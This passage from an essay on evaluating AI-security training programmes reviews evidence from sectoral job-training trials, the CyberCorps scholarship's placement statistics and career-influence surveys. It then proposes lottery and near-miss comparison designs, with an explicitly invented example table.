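Researchers have tested job training far more rigorously in other fields. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which suitable applicants get a place. The applicants who get a place and those who don't should have similar skills and motivation on average, so a later difference in earnings is probably due to the training.

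*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews trials of programmes that train low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry. The programmes screened applicants, taught job skills and soft skills, and gave practical support. Participants' earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training, and the gains persisted.

One of these programmes, WorkAdvance, ran at four providers in New York City, Tulsa and north-east Ohio, including Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for information technology jobs. It enrolled 2,564 people between June 2011 and June 2013 (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019, *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation*). Follow-up over three years showed that the effects of such training can last beyond two years and sometimes grow after that. A survey at six months, like the one behind BlueDot's placement figure,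 would miss these later effects.

Results differed greatly between providers. A policy brief published by New York City (2016) reports an earnings gain of 26% at the most effective provider, which evaluators generally identify as Per Scholas, and no gain at another. All four providers followed the same model, which included help finding jobs through close relationships with employers in the industry, continued coaching after people were hired, and quick help if they lost the job. The brief attributes the higher wages and employment to providers that successfully delivered the whole combination.

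Katz and colleagues found that WorkAdvance raised earnings by getting people into better-paid occupations and industries. This is the main reason to doubt that the effect would be as large for experienced security professionals, who already work in a well-paid occupation. J-PAL's *Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs* (2022), a summary of the same research, presents the training as a response to wage inequality. It was not meant for an engineer earning $180,000, who might even take a pay cut to work at an AI non-profit.

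Other lessons carry over better. Close ties to employers may matter as much in AI security as in IT support, so fellowships whose mentors work on security teams that are hiring may have an advantage. The difference in results between WorkAdvance providers is a reason not to judge fellowships or bootcamps as a category, since one could work well while another with the same curriculum has no effect. The trials also show that a selective programme can screen out unsuitable applicants and then assign places by lottery among the rest.

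### CyberCorps before and after the hiring freezes

The US government's CyberCorps Scholarship for Service has placed thousands of people in cybersecurity jobs. It pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years. Graduates must then work in cybersecurity for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. Most work in federal agencies, and some work in state governments, national laboratories or universities.

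The *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), from the National Science Foundation, which leads the programme, gives a placement rate of 95.3% as of October 2025, or 4,724 of 4,959 graduates since 2001. That total excludes 410 graduates who were still looking for a job and had not yet reached the 18-month deadline for starting one. Including them lowers the rate to about 88%.

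Even the 88% figure doesn't measure the scholarship's effect. Graduates who fail to complete their service must repay the money, so they have a strong incentive to take a qualifying job. Agencies can also hire them without the usual competition. Universities choose the students competitively, and many of these students could probably have found cybersecurity work at private companies. The scholarship may therefore mainly change where they work. This could still be worth the cost to a government that struggles to match private salaries.

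In NSF's evaluation, 72% of supervisors considered CyberCorps graduates better employees than other graduates in similar jobs. Even if they are right, a competitive scholarship would produce that result just by selecting stronger students. The evaluation drew on surveys, interviews, focus groups and visits to colleges, and NSF reports no comparison with similar students who did not get the scholarship.

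From February 2025, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew job offers to CyberCorps students, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). The National Security Agency had hired more graduates than any other employer, 846 of the 4,724 placed, but it was also under a hiring freeze. Senator Gillibrand's office noted that freeze in connection with a similar Defense Department scholarship. Organisers cancelled the next annual career fair in Washington. About 250 students organised privately, and many sought legal help to get out of their service obligations. One student expected to owe $150,000 on top of more than $100,000 of existing debt. Jobs with government contractors didn't count towards the obligation, and participants told CyberScoop that state and local jobs were just as scarce.

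The government's attempts to help had mixed results. In November 2025 the federal hiring policy agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), promised to extend the deadline for many graduates at once (Nextgov/FCW, *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students*, 2025). The following month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered 100 internships (Route Fifty, *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students*, 2025). By April 2026, CISA had cancelled that summer's internships because its parent department had no funding (CyberScoop, *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*). An OPM official was still confident of placing nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months.

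OPM also included CyberCorps participants in its recruitment for a new federal cybersecurity role with a two-year term, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*. The programme is continuing as CyberAICorps, which covers both AI and cybersecurity. NSF announced CyberAICorps awards to 14 universities in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*. It is unclear how many of the stranded graduates have since found qualifying jobs.

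The official placement rate barely reflected this. It was 94% in October 2023, according to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report*, and had risen slightly by October 2025, eight months after agencies began withdrawing offers. The rate covers every graduate since 2001, so one bad year changes it very little. Also, most graduates who can't find work aren't counted until their 18 months are up.

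CyberCorps takes students and binds them to an employer, so its placement rate is a poor forecast for experienced engineers who can go back to their old jobs. But hiring freezes should affect those engineers' placements too. The students' offers disappeared because employers stopped hiring, not because the students or the training had become worse. Likewise, while AI developers are expanding their security teams, almost any programme for good engineers will report plenty of placements. Comparing this year's participants with last year's is therefore unreliable. A fair comparison group has to be looking for work at the same time as the participants.

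CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reports that the people who run CyberCorps on campuses suggested considering other ways to judge the programme besides placing every recipient in the federal government.

### Asking people what influenced them

Funders in the effective altruism movement have often tried the cheaper method of asking people what led them to their present work. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future. It wanted to know which efforts to build the movement had helped them, so that it could make better grants.

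Open Philanthropy asked in several ways what had been important, and so produced more than one numerical measure. This is better than relying on one question, because a programme can look important on one measure and marginal on another. For example, someone may list ten things that helped but struggle to name one that changed their career.

The survey's main weakness is its sample. It was by invitation only, and most invitations went to people known to Open Philanthropy or its advisers. Open Philanthropy expected that it had missed many people doing valuable work because they were too new or too little known, or because it had misjudged them. It also described its views on which careers were valuable as quick guesses by a small group.

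Surveys of people in the field also omit those who never entered it, which is an even bigger gap when judging a training programme. Suppose twenty engineers attend a bootcamp and eight get jobs in AI security. In a survey of those eight, six say the bootcamp was important, and the organisers report that 75% of successful people credit it. That figure excludes the twelve who went back to their old jobs, as well as engineers who were hired without attending.

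People also find it hard to judge what they would have done without a programme. An engineer who enjoyed a fellowship and made friends there may believe it got them their job, having forgotten a recruiter's email from the month before. Others may underrate a programme because they prefer to credit their own ability. Respondents who hope for another grant also have a reason to overstate the programme's effect.

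In a 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users, 59% of respondents said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans, so both organisations could claim to have influenced most of the same people. When asked for the most influential source, 61% chose 80,000 Hours and 7% chose the centre. The 61% is unsurprising, since everyone surveyed used 80,000 Hours.

These surveys are still useful for learning how a programme helps. If most participants credit introductions and hardly anyone mentions the lectures, organisers can cut the lectures. But a funder can't use the answers to estimate how many placements the programme caused.

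### An evaluation the programmes could run

Small programmes can do much better than this without a large research budget. The most important step is to record which applicants were good enough to be admitted but narrowly missed a place, because they resemble participants far more than the average applicant does.

A lottery would make the comparison fairer still. If a bootcamp has twelve places, reviewers could admit the best six applicants outright, identify the next twelve as roughly equal, and draw lots for the remaining six places. Reviewers often can't reliably distinguish candidates near the cut-off, so the draw should not lower the quality of the intake much. Evaluators then compare the six who won the draw with the six who lost. They leave out the top six because no comparable applicants were turned away.

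Organisers who don't want a lottery can compare the people just above the cut-off with those just below it. This comparison is weaker than a lottery because reviewers may have had good reasons for their ranking. Organisers should record the scores before making offers, so that nobody can choose a flattering comparison group afterwards.

One bootcamp with six people in each group would take 25 rounds to reach 150 in each group. Four such programmes, each running two rounds a year, could together reach that number in a little over three years if they used the same questions and definitions. A large effect would show up sooner. Coefficient Giving or another shared funder is well placed to coordinate this, and could make using the same questions and definitions a condition of its grants.

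The application form should ask whether a person has already applied for frontier AI security jobs, how far they got, and what they expect to do if they are rejected. It should also request consent for later contact. Twelve and 24 months after the programme ends, organisers ask both groups for:

- their job title and employer, and whether the work protects frontier models
- the date they started, and whether they are still in the job
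- any other grants, fellowships, bootcamps or events they used
- the jobs they applied for and did not get

Applicants who narrowly miss a place often join another programme. If someone rejected by Heron then gets into MATS, comparing them with a Heron fellow shows what Heron adds when MATS is also available. This is the right comparison for a funder deciding whether to support Heron, but it can't show what would happen if all the programmes closed.

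Getting replies from rejected applicants is the hardest part, because they have no obligation to the organisers. Surveying 300 people twice and paying $50 per reply would cost at most $30,000, plus staff time. That is less than half the cost of one additional placement in the invented bootcamp. Public career profiles could fill some gaps, although those of security professionals may be more likely than most to be sparse or out of date.

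Missing replies can reverse the result. In this invented example, four programmes have combined a year of admissions:

| After 12 months | Admitted | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| People followed | 48 | 48 |
| Replied | 44 | 31 |
| In a frontier AI security job, of those who replied | 18 (41%) | 7 (23%) |
| Lowest and highest possible number in such jobs | 18 to 22 | 7 to 24 |

The programmes seem to have raised the placement rate by 18 percentage points. But near-miss applicants would have had the higher rate if all 17 of those who didn't reply had found jobs and none of the four participants who didn't reply had. This is unlikely, but readers can only consider the possibility if the programmes publish how many people they followed and how many replied.

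CyberCorps is a model for what to publish. US law requires NSF to report placement rates, job titles, how long graduates take to find a job and how long they stay in it. *Cybersecurity Workforce* (GAO, 2022), a federal audit, found that the agencies running CyberCorps had fully met only 13 of 19 selected legal requirements. But an outsider could still recalculate the placement rate, because NSF had published the number of graduates it left out (410). AI security programmes could publish similar counts voluntarily.

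With the participant's permission, the organisers could call the hiring manager for perhaps ten minutes to help establish who else might have filled the job. They could ask how long the post had been open, whether there was another candidate worth hiring, and why the manager chose the participant. Managers may be too polite to say that the fellowship made no difference, so their answer about how long the post had been open is probably the most reliable.
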